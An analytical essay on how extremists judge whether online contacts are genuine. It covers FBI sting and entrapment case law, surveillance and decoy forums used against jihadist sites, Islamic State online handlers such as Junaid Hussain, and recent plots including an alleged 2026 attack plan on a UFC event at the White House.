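The informant and the agent also took part in the group's discussions about keeping its activities secret. The members evidently worried about surveillance, but not enough about who was present. The informant may have introduced the agent, which would explain how quickly the group accepted a newcomer. If so, the members relied on a personal endorsement, as al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia did, but it didn't protect them because the informant was also an impostor.

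It is unclear how early the informant arrived, which matters to any claim that the FBI planted the idea of an attack. Brad Crowder, an activist who went to prison after a 2008 investigation involving a different informant, told The Intercept that the informant might have suggested the attack. A plea agreement from October 2026 gives some evidence against that suggestion. According to MyNewsLA's *Member of Extremist Group Pleads Guilty to Role in SoCal Bomb Plot* (2026), Dante Gaffield admitted one count of providing and attempting to provide material support. He said he thought the group was an advocacy organisation when he first encountered it that summer, but that by October Carroll was arguing for violence.

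That was a month before the informant's first known contact with the group, though the affidavit dates the contact to "at least" late November, so it may have begun earlier. Gaffield also had a reason to agree with the prosecutors, who would have a say in his sentence. In December 2025 they charged Carroll and another alleged member, Zachary Page, with conspiracy to use a weapon of mass destruction, and charged both of them and Tina Lai with material support and firearms offences.

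### Whether the targets could have acted alone

Many critics argue that most people caught in stings could not have carried out an attack without the government's help. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk estimated that only about 9% of jihadist prosecutions, and 5% of those involving an informant, had probably stopped a genuine threat. Aziz found evidence of mental illness in at least 155 of the 646 cases and described many targets as poor, isolated and inept. Both studies rely on judgments about what people would have done if the FBI had left them alone, which nobody can observe.

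The Newburgh case is one of the strongest for the critics. An FBI informant offered James Cromitie $250,000, a barbershop and a holiday to join a plot to bomb synagogues and attack an air force base. The trial judge said Cromitie was too inept for any real terrorist to recruit. All four defendants went to prison, but a federal judge later granted them compassionate release and called the case an "FBI-orchestrated conspiracy".

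Prosecutors in the same case argued that it did not matter whether the men could have acted alone. In their sentencing memorandum, which Norris quotes, they said the danger lay in the defendants' "willingness to submit to a person they thought was a terrorist". A defence lawyer told Norris that an FBI agent had said of a suspect, "we gave him a test and he failed." Agents and prosecutors also believed that a real recruiter might approach such people if an informant did not.

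Norris replies that nobody has found these highly active recruiters, and that no terrorist recruiter on record has kept raising his offer to someone reluctant and incompetent. The second point is strong, but the first goes too far, since Islamic State members did guide attackers in other countries through online messages. Both points also assume that recruiters will not spend limited time and money on unpromising people. A handler that could write to thousands of people with little time or money would have less reason to be selective.

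Akhtar fits the critics' description less well than Cromitie does. He needed help to make a bomb, but he already had guns and had followed a possible victim before he met an undercover agent in person. Without the FBI, he might have shot someone, or he might have kept talking without acting. His guilty plea does not show which he would have done, because he could have committed the offence he admitted without being capable of an attack.

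Officials have also defended stings as a deterrent. Agents told one of Norris's interviewees that if every Muslim thought the person they were talking to might be an informant, it would become impossible to discuss violent plots. A former FBI informant believed that publicity about stings made people abandon their plans. But a former agent doubted that his colleagues expected stings to deter terrorists, who he said were "pretty suspicious already".

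These opinions come from a few of 37 interviews, 24 with lawyers and only two with former FBI agents. If the former agent is right, a new sting does little to make already cautious people more careful. Norris also says entrapment might increase the risk of terrorism. Court records cannot show which effect is larger.

### Entrapment in US courts

Under US federal law, a defendant can claim entrapment if the government induced him to commit the crime. Prosecutors can defeat the claim by proving he was predisposed, meaning he was ready to commit that kind of crime before the government approached him. The Supreme Court developed this test in cases that didn't involve terrorism, and lower courts now apply it to terrorism cases.

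In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informant met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informant repeatedly asked Sherman to find him drugs and said the treatment was not working. Sherman put him off at first but eventually agreed. The Court ruled that this was entrapment and that Sherman's old drug convictions did not show he was ready to sell drugs when the informant approached him.

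In *United States v. Russell* (1973), by contrast, the Court upheld the conviction. An undercover agent had supplied a scarce chemical to men who were making methamphetamine, and one of them argued that the government had become too involved in the crime. The Court ruled against him because he was predisposed to commit it, but left open the possibility that the state's conduct might one day be so outrageous that a conviction would violate due process. Under this ruling, supplying a predisposed suspect with something he could not easily get himself is not in itself entrapment.

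*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) is the closest of the three to an online sting. Government agencies wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months, in the names of invented organisations and a fictitious pen pal, before he ordered illegal pornography depicting minors. The Court overturned his conviction five to four because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before the letters began, rather than as a result of them.

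This rule appears to protect someone whom an informant has spent months encouraging, but in terrorism cases prosecutors can often point to what the defendant posted online before the sting started. Aziz objects that prosecutors treat extreme but lawful speech as proof that the speaker was ready to commit violence. Norris adds that juries and judges often use circular reasoning, concluding that the defendant must have been predisposed because the inducement worked.

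Some judges have required more than willingness to commit the crime. In *United States v. Hollingsworth*, a 1994 money-laundering case, Judge Richard Posner wrote for a federal appeals court that a defendant must also have been in a position to commit the crime without the government's help. In terrorism cases, this test would favour people who wanted to carry out an attack but lacked the means. Aziz reports that other federal appeals courts use different lists of factors, so the outcome may depend on where the trial takes place.

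The entrapment defence has a poor record. Of the 36 defendants in Aziz's data who raised it, 27 were found guilty at trial, eight pleaded guilty and one was still awaiting trial. In *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019), Norris attributes the failures partly to the law itself and partly to events before the verdict. Many defendants plead guilty or choose another defence, and in some cases prosecutors have acted improperly or informants and police have manipulated evidence.

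But verdict counts miss some effects of entrapment claims. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) found that these claims had contributed to full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences in several terrorism cases. Prosecutors have also freed people whom a jury had already convicted, dropping the charges to avoid losing on entrapment at a retrial. This is compatible with Aziz's result, because an entrapment claim can help sway a jury without being the only reason for an acquittal.

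Setbacks in court also changed how the FBI ran stings. A lawyer told Norris that the authorities at first thought it too risky to give suspects fake bombs, in case the suspects disappeared and carried out a real attack. Then juries twice failed to reach verdicts on most of the defendants in the "Liberty City Seven" case, in which a group of Miami men allegedly plotted to attack buildings. According to a former agent, this persuaded the bureau to add "bells and whistles", such as having suspects press the button on a fake bomb. Jurors can understand an act like that more easily than months of talk.

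### England and the European Court of Human Rights

Entrapment is not a defence in English law, but a judge who finds that the state went too far can stop the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. The leading decision is *R v Looseley* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled on two drug cases together.

In the first, an undercover officer was given a man's name as a possible source of heroin and telephoned him. The man readily agreed to supply it, and the Lords let his conviction stand. In the second, officers offered a man cheap contraband cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin, although he said he had little to do with it. He eventually obtained some. The trial judge stopped that case, and the Lords thought he was right.

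The Lords asked whether the police had done more than give the defendant an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime. Judges should consider, among other things, whether the police had reasonable grounds for suspicion, whether senior officers properly supervised the operation, and how much pressure the defendant faced. A defendant's predisposition does not by itself make the operation acceptable. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk want US law to move in a similar direction by requiring reasonable suspicion before the government induces anyone to commit a crime.

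The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar approach in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998). Two plain-clothes officers asked a man they suspected of small-scale drug dealing to find them heroin. He led them to Francisco Teixeira de Castro, who obtained the drugs. Teixeira de Castro had no criminal record and was not under investigation. The Court held that the officers had incited the offence instead of investigating "in an essentially passive manner", and that nothing suggested he would have committed it without them. It ruled that his conviction violated his right to a fair trial, despite the public interest in fighting drug trafficking.

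These decisions put more weight on how the state behaved than the US test does. An English judge in a case like Akhtar's would ask why the police had contacted him and who first suggested violence. A written record of the conversation could help answer both. Wahid told The Intercept that online stings generally leave a log of everything the suspect and the informant wrote, whereas an informant who meets someone in person can switch off the recorder.

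## Observed communities: what suspicion does to extremist forums and chats

People who grew suspicious and stopped replying rarely appear in court records, but they may have kept posting in forums and chat groups. Members of these communities argue about whom to trust and accuse one another of working for the state, and researchers have been reading their posts for more than twenty years.

### Arabic-language jihadist forums

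Thomas Hegghammer, who found no evidence that al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia looked for members online, also studied jihadi forums. His chapter *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums* uses public material from Arabic-language sites between 2006 and 2011. He found that distrust was high and direct recruitment rare, and that trust declined as the authorities policed the forums more heavily. In 2014 people still used the forums, but mainly to share propaganda and debate ideology, not to recruit or coordinate attacks.

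Members gave up risky dealings but kept talking, as the plotter's decision rule predicts. Some trust between individuals also survived. Hegghammer attributes this to the forums' reputation systems and to a few signs of sincerity that took a lot of time to produce. The time required would deter a casual impostor more than an intelligence officer, who is paid for it.

In a talk reported by the Yale Daily News, Hegghammer said that distrust had risen "to the point of paranoia" in the late 2000s and that accusations made up a growing share of what he read. Government agents posing as jihadists had drawn some well-known forum users into plots and arrested them, which alarmed the other users. He thought spreading distrust was much cheaper than tracking everyone individually.

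Christopher Sullivan, a researcher at the event, suggested comparing jihadist forums with other kinds of forum to find out whether policing had caused the distrust or whether people distrust one another online anyway. Hegghammer's dates partly answer this. Members were anonymous from the start and trust fell later, so anonymity alone does not explain the decline.

The Dutch intelligence service took the forums more seriously. In a report on jihadism online, it called a set of hidden "core forums" the driving force behind the global jihad movement (AIVD, 2012). Both views could be right, since a forum can spread a movement's ideas even if its members never recruit one another. But a researcher who relies on public material will also see less of hidden forums than an intelligence service does.

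### Why members believed the propaganda

Members who doubted one another were still fairly confident that official videos and statements were authentic. Hegghammer attributes this to the fact that certain organisations vetted the material and that the video formats were hard to fake. The second reason is weaker now that AI systems can generate convincing video.

In *The Dynamics of the Creation, Evolution, and Disappearance of Terrorist Internet Forums*, the political scientist Manuel Torres-Soriano explains how the vetting worked. He monitored seven leading jihadist forums from January 2011 to June 2012. The most important intermediary was the Al-Fajr Media Center, which received propaganda from al-Qaeda and its affiliates and passed it to forums it trusted. The forums put official statements in a section where ordinary users could not normally post. A reader who trusted Al-Fajr therefore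 did not need to judge each video for himself.

An unknown member who sent a private message had no such backing, and trusting him could cost far more.

Jihadist groups tightened these arrangements in response to forgeries. *The Vulnerabilities of Online Terrorism* (Torres Soriano, 2012) describes several. The Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades, which existed only as a name on the internet, claimed responsibility for a power failure in the United States in 2003 and the London bombings of 2005. Readers of al-Qaeda's Saudi magazine once found two completely different versions of issue 14. The publishers then told them to trust only a web address that would be announced in advance to the magazine's mailing list.

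Relying on one intermediary made the system fragile. In the summer of 2010 members of al-Faloja, then the leading forum, found that most of the first issue of *Inspire*, al-Qaeda's English-language magazine, was unreadable. Moderators warned that someone had compromised the site, users panicked, and it went offline for several days. Although only one document had been damaged, Al-Fajr no longer trusted the forum and stopped supplying it with material. The administrators therefore announced, about a month after the site returned, that it would close. Newspapers later reported that the British intelligence service MI6 had replaced pages of the magazine with computer code from a website of cupcake recipes.

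### The private messages of Ansar al-Mujahideen

Researchers rarely see forum members' private messages, but a Spanish criminal case provided an exception. In August 2010, police in Alicante arrested Faisal Errai, a 26-year-old Moroccan who ran the Ansar al-Mujahideen forum. He cooperated with investigators and told them where he had hidden a memory card containing copies of the forum, including its users' private messages. The card held 13,018 entries from November 2008 to January 2010.

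Torres-Soriano (2014), in *The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management*, found constant suspicion in the trial papers, which include about a thousand pages of translated messages. Administrators intervened more often to keep out infiltrators than to correct members' beliefs. They restricted one user's access because his questions sounded like an intelligence service's, and they deleted links to unfamiliar jihadist websites in case they were traps.

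Fear also left the forum short of staff. One administrator, overwhelmed with video editing, complained that he could not find help because "everyone is afraid they will end up in jail". Errai told a colleague that he sometimes felt like shutting the network down because he had nobody to supervise it. Errai coordinated his helpers without knowing their names or where they lived, and one of the most active turned out to be about 100 kilometres away from him.

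Some accusations had little to do with spies. When Ansar al-Mujahideen began to attract users, people at established forums spread rumours about it, and two of those forums expelled its representatives. A few of its leaders suspected an American plot to divide the movement, but most blamed envy. They responded with a banner displaying a letter of support from Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi, an influential Jordanian-Palestinian preacher. Hegghammer observed that accusations were increasing, but rivalry could have produced some of them.

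Suspicion also did not stop the forum from growing. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Beacon for Extremists*, published in early 2010, counted 3,784 registered users and nearly 57,000 posts. Torres-Soriano reports about 5,500 users and more than 100,000 posts by the time of Errai's arrest that August. Some of the new accounts may have belonged to journalists, researchers and intelligence officers, or to people who already had an account.

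The trial papers also contain evidence that some recruitment happened online. According to Torres-Soriano, Errai advised volunteers on how to reach armed groups in Afghanistan, Chechnya and Somalia once he was satisfied that they were credible. He also connected people whose skills might complement one another in an attack, and he tried to coordinate a cell that planned to strike in Belgium. Errai had himself entered the movement when a Saudi recruiter contacted him online in 2007. He had never fought, but his years of work for the cause at a computer made up for it.

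Hegghammer called recruitment rare, not absent, so both studies can be right. Public posts would understate how much recruiting took place in private messages. The trial papers may overstate it, because investigators chose what to translate and Errai hoped to benefit from cooperating. Errai also had an advantage over most strangers. As an administrator, he could look through a volunteer's past posts before deciding whether to help him, and the volunteer could see that Errai ran a forum that al-Maqdisi had endorsed.

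### Forums run by the state

The administrators had good reason to fear traps. A decoy platform is a website, forum or service that the state secretly runs to observe its users. Intelligence services have run several for jihadists. Torres-Soriano reports that the AIVD ran a false jihadist website, which let it monitor messages and infect visitors' computers with spyware.

The best-known case became public in March 2010, when the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had run a jihadist forum for years. In 2008 American military officials concluded that terrorists were using the forum to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq, and they shut it down despite the CIA's objections. The shutdown also accidentally knocked out about 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, according to Gizmodo.

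The *Post* did not name the forum. In Jihadica's *Spy Forums*, Hegghammer wrote that it was probably al-Hesbah, and two colleagues who monitored the forums agreed. Al-Hesbah was popular with Saudi activists and would have been the most valuable target. The dates did not fit perfectly, since the *Post* article mentioned events in early 2008 and al-Hesbah went down in November.

If Hegghammer is right, some jihadists had identified the decoy years earlier. In 2006 members of a rival forum, Tajdeed, blamed al-Hesbah for the arrest of 40 militants in Saudi Arabia and said that Saudi intelligence had penetrated it. Many people kept using al-Hesbah. When another leading forum, Ekhlaas, disappeared in September 2008, someone posted a link to what looked like a new version. Jihadica's *Closure of Forums Breeds Paranoia, Carpetbaggers* (2008) describes how members suspected a trap and advised one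 another to wait until a link appeared on al-Hesbah. They may therefore have relied on the CIA to tell them which links were safe.

Al-Hesbah may also have helped a real attacker. One of its moderators, the Jordanian doctor Humam al-Balawi, had built a reputation among jihadists by writing on forums. If Al-Hesbah was a decoy, the CIA had helped give him an audience. In December 2009 he blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees and contractors and a Jordanian intelligence officer.

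In *How to Erode Terrorists' Trust in Cyberspace*, Torres-Soriano (2022) argues that the mere suspicion of a state-run decoy can paralyse a genuine community. Administrators hid content from unregistered visitors and monitored members more strictly, which made discussion less lively and drove users away. Precautions could also arouse suspicion. In September 2010 activists announced a new forum that would admit only people with a long record of posting on al-Tahadi, an established site. Al-Tahadi's members asked who had authorised it, and the administrators dropped the plan.

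The seven forums that Torres-Soriano monitored went offline an average of 3.1 times each in eighteen months, for about 25 days at a time, so the average forum was unavailable for roughly a seventh of the period. Cyberattacks caused some of these outages, but administrators caused others by closing their sites to search for infiltrators or to avoid an expected attack. After an outage, they expelled an average of 0.6% of users and deleted 9.5% of posts. Torres-Soriano infers that the expelled users had been very active. If so, each purge removed either busy impostors or some of the forum's keenest supporters, and the figures are not enough to tell which.

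Users took a forum's long-term stability as a sign that an intelligence service was protecting it, and a cyberattack as a sign that it was genuine.

It is harder to say how much this contributed to the forums' decline. In *The Role of Honeypots and Sabotage in State-Based Operations Against Online Jihadism* (2023), Torres-Soriano concludes that decoys and sabotage had considerable success in reducing terrorist activity online. But he acknowledged in 2022 that most of the evidence comes from deliberate leaks by officials, who tend to exaggerate their achievements, while jihadists blame the enemy for their own mistakes. People also had other reasons to leave, and many may simply have preferred Twitter. A 2021 article from the research network GNET observes that platforms which are hard to join mainly attract activists with ties to an organisation or a record in the movement, and that most jihadist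 activism takes place on ordinary social media.

### A recruit who was probably a reporter

Researchers have been fooled too. In January 2015 Laura Huey and Hina Kalyal were following about 79 Twitter accounts that supported the Islamic State and appeared to belong to women when they noticed a new one whose owner seemed to be a Canadian teenager. She joked with other women in the network, asked for private messages about travelling to Syria, and wrote publicly to a well-known recruiter. In *‘Questions about Dawlah. DM me, plz.’*, Huey and Kalyal (2015) say they had some doubts but treated the account as genuine. They used its activity to start a list of signs that a young woman might be about to leave, and considered whether to report her to the authorities.

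The account disappeared after three weeks, by which time they had collected 37 tweets. A colleague later told them that it belonged to a newspaper reporter investigating recruitment, and that he had warned the reporter to close it before the security services noticed it. The identification rests on the colleague's word. A journalist at the newspaper denied that the account was his, but did not deny that his colleagues used such methods.

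The case shows that an impostor could pass in public among real supporters. It is not known whether the recruiter believed her, because any reply would have been private. The case also raises doubts about research that relies on social media accounts, because a study of how trusting extremists are may include police officers and reporters who are pretending to be trusting. *Studying Jihadists on Social Media*, a review of how researchers collect social media data, found that samples were prone to bias and that researchers had not checked them well enough to support reliable conclusions.

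Julia Ebner, a researcher who went undercover among jihadist women, was also accepted easily. In RNZ's *Julia Ebner*, an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster, she says that members generally asked few questions until attacks took place in Indonesia. Many then feared that security agencies had infiltrated their networks. A group's suspicion can evidently change quickly, so studies done before and after a wave of attacks or arrests may find very different levels of trust.

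### "Okay, fed"

Users of American far-right sites now habitually accuse strangers of being federal agents. *Deplatformed*, Covucci's column for the *Daily Dot*, describes patriots.win, a successor to Reddit's pro-Trump forum, where "okay fed" is a standard reply to people who call for violence, people who defend the white nationalist group Patriot Front, and people with silly ideas for annoying the left. One user warned that calling everyone a fed was itself an FBI tactic.

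The fear has some basis. The FBI had informants among the Proud Boys, a far-right group involved in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and informants played a large part in the investigation of a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor. Covucci thinks users exaggerate the number of agents but that their concern is real.

But the accusation is a poor measure of that concern, because it is easy to make and people use it as an insult, a joke or a way to end an argument. A meme on the site defined a fed as anyone "who does more activism than me", which suggests that the accusation can also excuse doing nothing. Someone who types "okay fed" in public may still answer a private message. Participants in a Century Foundation discussion of American militias likewise regard open communications as public relations rather than a place for planning.

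Even a joking accusation may make people reluctant to propose violence where others can see. But it will not help them find an informant, because they accuse genuine members as readily as impostors.

Accelerationists, who want to bring about social collapse through violence, have more to lose than most users of patriots.win. In September 2024 the US authorities arrested the alleged leaders of the Terrorgram Collective, a neo-Nazi accelerationist network on the messaging service Telegram. PBS's *Neo-Nazi Telegram Users Panic Amid Crackdown and Arrest of Alleged Leaders* reports that users discussed moving to other services, but that some warned that American intelligence probably controlled one of them, Signal. Telegram then announced that it would give the police certain information about its users. ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*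 reports that this confirmed the accelerationists' suspicions and that some moved to another platform.

These users worried mainly about who could read their messages, which is a separate problem from whether their contacts were genuine. Moving to a new platform solves only the first problem, since an informant in the group can move with everyone else. ISD also found that a bot account it had linked to the Terrorgram Collective was urging people to join the new platform. It is not known how many followed the bot's advice, and those who did may have trusted the people they thought were behind it. Still, the network's supporters evidently thought an automated account was worth using to direct a frightened audience.

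Past infiltration has not stopped neo-Nazis from gathering in new places. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum “Fash Front” Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement* describes a growing forum that appeared in 2025 and presents itself as a successor to the defunct neo-Nazi site Iron March. The organisation campaigns against such groups, so it has some reason to emphasise the threat, but a growing forum must be admitting people its founders do not know.

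Some strangers that far-right users meet online may work for foreign governments. Tell MAMA's *The Risk of Foreign Influence on the UK Far Right* (2025) cites a *Guardian* report that Telegram channels linked to Russia were offering to pay for attacks on British mosques. Someone who saw such an offer would have to consider that it might come from a hostile state, as well as from the police, a swindler or a real sympathiser.

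### Whether younger, looser networks are less careful

The jihadist forums had administrators, rules and a recognised source of propaganda. Many newer networks are collections of chats and channels that anyone can join, and some of their members are children. As one would expect, there is some evidence that members of these networks are less careful than those on the forums.

Working with the television programme *Frontline*, ProPublica investigated Telegram's role in far-right violence and found that extremists had used the service to plan and advertise crimes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* describes a 12-year-old French boy who downloaded more than 1,700 jihadist videos between December 2023 and June 2024. He ran accounts on six platforms, posted execution videos, and talked to Islamic State supporters on Telegram and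 Discord. A court convicted him in August 2024 of publicly defending terrorism. According to Errai's colleague, adult men had been afraid to upload even one photograph fifteen years earlier.

The comparison is unfair because the colleague was describing people who had refused to help, while the boy is known because the police caught him. Careful teenagers would be much harder to find. The type of platform may also matter more than age, because posting a video on an ordinary social network takes a few seconds and does not feel like joining an organisation. A 12-year-old may have little idea of what he is risking, in which case his behaviour is weak evidence of whether he trusts the people he talks to.

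Experienced activists also made elementary mistakes. Errai ran a forum that treated newcomers as possible spies and warned its members not to reveal even their country. The police eventually traced him because he had registered one of the forum's web addresses with his own contact details.

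## Case reports: when people followed handlers they had never met

Some extremists still took instructions from people they knew only through messages, despite the suspicion on forums. The best-documented cases date from the years when the Islamic State held territory in Syria and Iraq. Virtual entrepreneurs were Islamic State members who encouraged or guided attackers abroad through online messages, often on encrypted services.

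US court filings show that virtual entrepreneurs had a role in 14 terrorism cases against 19 people in the United States. Eight of the cases involved plots or attacks inside the country. The Islamic State inspired 38 such plots and attacks between March 2014 and March 2017, so handlers abroad were in touch with the plotters in at least 21% of them. The share was higher in Europe, where 19 of 38 plots and attacks between 2014 and October 2016 involved online instructions from the group's networks.

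These shares may be too low, because investigators can miss encrypted conversations. In May 2015 Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi attacked an exhibition of cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas. According to the FBI's director, one of them exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas that day, and the FBI could not read them. But contact with a handler does not prove that the handler caused the attack. Simpson, for example, had tried to join al-Shabaab, a jihadist group in Somalia, in 2009, five years before the Islamic State declared its caliphate.

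### Junaid Hussain

Junaid Hussain, a British hacker, left for Syria in 2013 while on bail. He became the best-known member of a group of about a dozen mainly Western operatives in Raqqa whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". He was in contact with people in six of the eight American plots.

One of them was Munir Abdulkader of Ohio. He opened Twitter accounts in July 2014 to express support for the Islamic State, came across Hussain among its other supporters and wrote to him. By the spring of 2015 Hussain was in effect his handler. Abdulkader wanted to go to Syria, but the two decided that airports had become too dangerous, and Hussain persuaded him to plan an attack in the United States. Hussain first told him to kidnap a soldier and later suggested attacking a police station.

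Others wanted Hussain's approval. Munther Omar Saleh, from New York, asked him whether a friend could deliberately die in an attack on the police. Hussain said the friend could, if he had no other way to fight them. Jihadists used to put this question to religious scholars, but Hussain was a former hacker whom Saleh knew online.

Abdulkader and Saleh had apparently never met Hussain, but he was a celebrity among English-speaking supporters, who knew his name and which group he had joined. Someone who wrote to him only had to work out whether the account was really his, not whether an unknown person was sincere. Other supporters could help verify the account.

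Introductions made this easier. Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, from Minnesota, had been debating Islamic State members on social media when he was put in touch with Hussain and another member of the Legion. Emanuel Lutchman, from New York state, found the contact details of a handler called Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani in a document the Islamic State had put online. By publishing them, the group vouched for al-Sudani much as al-Qaeda's media centre had vouched for videos on the forums.

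Lutchman and Abdulkader also contacted their handlers first. An informant who sent unsolicited messages would have had no part in that choice, but a fake account in a handler's name might have caught them.

Handlers and recruits could get to know each other over several months. Before the Garland attack, Simpson asked a Somali-American jihadist known as Miski to have his dreams interpreted. Simpson once scolded a contact for being careless on Twitter, writing, "I expect a higher level of security from you my brother." He worried that outsiders might be reading the messages, but he seems to have had little doubt that his contacts were who they claimed to be.

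Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former member of the US Army National Guard, had met an Islamic State facilitator in person in Nigeria before he first wrote to al-Sudani. Al-Sudani later arranged for him to receive $700 in two payments through a relative in Sierra Leone. Sending money is better evidence than talk that a contact is genuine, but an informant could easily have afforded the same amount.

Rachid Kassim built a following in France through his own Telegram channel, where readers could become familiar with him before they exchanged private messages. He is thought to have orchestrated more than half of the 17 plots French authorities foiled in 2016. Investigators also linked him to at least two plots that they had first attributed to people acting alone.

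Not everyone did what a handler asked. Hussain and his colleague wanted Ali-Skelton to carry out an attack in the United States, and he refused. He is one of the 19 people in the American cases only because a court later convicted him of lying about the contact.

### What became of the eight American plots

Only the Garland attack reached its intended target, and the police killed both gunmen before they could get inside.

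| Plotters | Handler | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson, Soofi and an accomplice | Hussain, Miski | Both gunmen died outside the venue |
| Rahim, Wright and Rovinski | Hussain | Investigators shot Rahim when he came at them with a knife |
| Saleh and Mumuni | Hussain | Mumuni stabbed an FBI agent, who was wearing body armour, during a search |
| Abdulkader | Hussain | Pleaded guilty |
| Sullivan | Hussain | Talked to an undercover agent; arrested |
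| Aziz | Hussain, Khan | Arrested; police found weapons at his home |
| Lutchman | al-Sudani | All three accomplices worked for the FBI |
| Jalloh | al-Sudani | Handler introduced him to an informant |

Informants or undercover agents got inside at least three of the eight plots. In two of these, the distant handler was genuine but the accomplices nearby were not. Al-Sudani wanted Jalloh to plan an attack with another of his contacts in the United States, who turned out to be an FBI informant. Jalloh was right that al-Sudani was a real member of the Islamic State, but al-Sudani was no better than Jalloh at recognising an informant, so his recommendation was not good evidence that the contact was genuine.

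In North Carolina, Justin Sullivan's father called the emergency services because he was disturbed by his son's behaviour, which included destroying Buddha statues. An undercover agent then got Sullivan to talk about his plans.

Only one of the eight plots dates from 2016. Air strikes killed Hussain and two other members of the Legion in 2015 and 2016, and al-Sudani died in April 2016. The drop in plots may therefore have been due more to a shortage of credible handlers than to growing suspicion among their followers. The 21% is also a poor guide to how many extremists will trust a stranger, because it depends heavily on one famous man.

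### A study of 231 Islamic State supporters

*The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021) covers a much larger group of 231 people who acted for the Islamic State between 2012 and 2019, including attackers, people who travelled or tried to travel to its territory, and people who helped others. Four coders used court documents, news reports and academic studies to record what each person had done online and offline.

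More than four-fifths had communicated online with people who shared their views, but this did not replace meeting in person. Those with an online network had about seven times the odds of also having an offline one, and about ten times the odds of trying to recruit people face to face. Lutchman, a typical case, took directions from al-Sudani online while he planned the attack at meetings with the three men from the FBI.

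People with online networks had about a third of other people's odds of success and 2.4 times their odds of arrest. An attack counted as a success if it went ahead, and a journey counted as one if the traveller reached Islamic State territory. Heather Coffman, one of those who failed, had displayed her support for the group on Facebook. The FBI noticed and assigned an undercover agent to her, and she tried to help the agent travel to Syria.

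Some of these differences probably come from how the data were collected, because the coders treated a behaviour as absent if a file did not mention it. Prosecutors write long accounts of people they have charged, but little is known about many of those who reached Syria. The files were therefore more likely to omit the online contacts of people who reached Syria, which would make people without networks look more successful than they were. Long files would also tend to mention both online and offline contacts, which would strengthen the apparent link between the two. Whittaker acknowledges that gaps in the files could skew the results.

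The study also counted undercover agents as members of a person's network, because it examined whom people believed they were talking to. An arrested person whose only online friend worked for the FBI would therefore count as having an online network. This is a reasonable way to study behaviour, but it means the four-fifths figure includes misplaced trust as well as real contact with other supporters.

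Encryption made no significant difference to success, though only about a fifth of the group used it. Haris Qamar, for example, bought gift cards and used an encrypted service to send them to people he believed were Islamic State fighters.

### Teenage networks in Europe

More recent plots in Europe have often involved teenagers who found one another online and had no well-known handler. In one week in March 2024, police in France, Belgium and Switzerland arrested ten minors and an 18-year-old who belonged to the same closed chat group. The eleven were allegedly sharing Islamic State propaganda, and some appeared to be planning an attack on a concert hall in Brussels. It is unclear how many of the group were involved in the plan.

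UN monitors later reported that European authorities had broken up four cells with a total of 25 minors. The members had met in the same online groups and were in the final stages of preparing simultaneous attacks in several cities. Across Europe, police arrested 42 people under 18 in 2024 over Islamic State attacks, plans or propaganda.

These teenagers had much less official vetting to rely on than earlier jihadists did. A researcher who tracked the Islamic State's supporters online counted 93 unofficial outlets, many apparently run by small groups of people in different places. One outlet claimed the Islamic State's official approval and gathered nearly 11,000 followers across seven Facebook pages. Following a page takes little effort, so the follower count is weak evidence of trust, but the outlet was also recruiting people to help it.

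The outlets call some supporters on TikTok "LARPers", after live-action role-playing games, to suggest that they are only pretending. The insult is about whether someone is serious, so a police officer who posts enough of the right videos might escape it.

Teenagers can also become handlers. In March 2024 Spanish police arrested an 18-year-old in Barcelona who had created his own Islamic State channel and given four people in Sweden instructions for an attack. He was also in contact with a teenager in Canada, whom police later arrested for attempting to facilitate an attack on a pro-Israel rally. The 18-year-old had nothing like Hussain's reputation or position, which suggests that a handler may not need them if his followers already feel they belong to the same group.

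### The alleged plot against a UFC event at the White House

American prosecutors describe something similar among adults. On 14 June 2026 the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company, held a show on the South Lawn of the White House. Two days later the Justice Department announced in *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* that the FBI had stopped an attack on the show. By July prosecutors had charged eight men, aged 19 to 32, from six states. Two, Tycen Proper and Chandler Scaggs, pleaded not guilty that month, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *White House UFC Attack Plot Suspects Enter Plea* (2026).

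According to an FBI affidavit described in *FBI disrupts a planned attack on the White House UFC cage-fighting show* (Tucker, 2026), some members of the group began talking in March in a TikTok group called "Vanguard of the Old". The more serious members moved to an encrypted service, where the main chat had about 19 participants. The FBI believes that a man who called himself "Shepherd" planned and directed the attack there, and it identified him as Abraham Alvarez of Omaha, Nebraska. If so, within about three months of the group's first conversations, several people were preparing to risk their lives on the instructions of someone they knew by a pseudonym.

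The members apparently had to judge one another almost entirely by what they said. Proper's parents said he had quit his job and was getting ready to join people he had met online who claimed to be former soldiers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* alleges that the group sorted its members into tiers and that those in the first had committed to breaking the law and possibly going into hiding, but an informant could have made the same commitment.

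Neither of the Justice Department's announcements mentions an informant. Proper's mother had contacted the local police because she was worried about the guns he was buying and the people he was talking to online. Like Sullivan's father, she didn't need access to the chat to see that something was wrong. Fox LA's *2 California men charged in thwarted drone and sniper plot* reports that the FBI interviewed Proper on 11 June and that he identified two other members by their social media accounts.

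After Proper's arrest the others lost contact with him, which a cautious group might have taken as a warning. Scaggs allegedly said he was still willing to take part and arranged for someone else to drive him.

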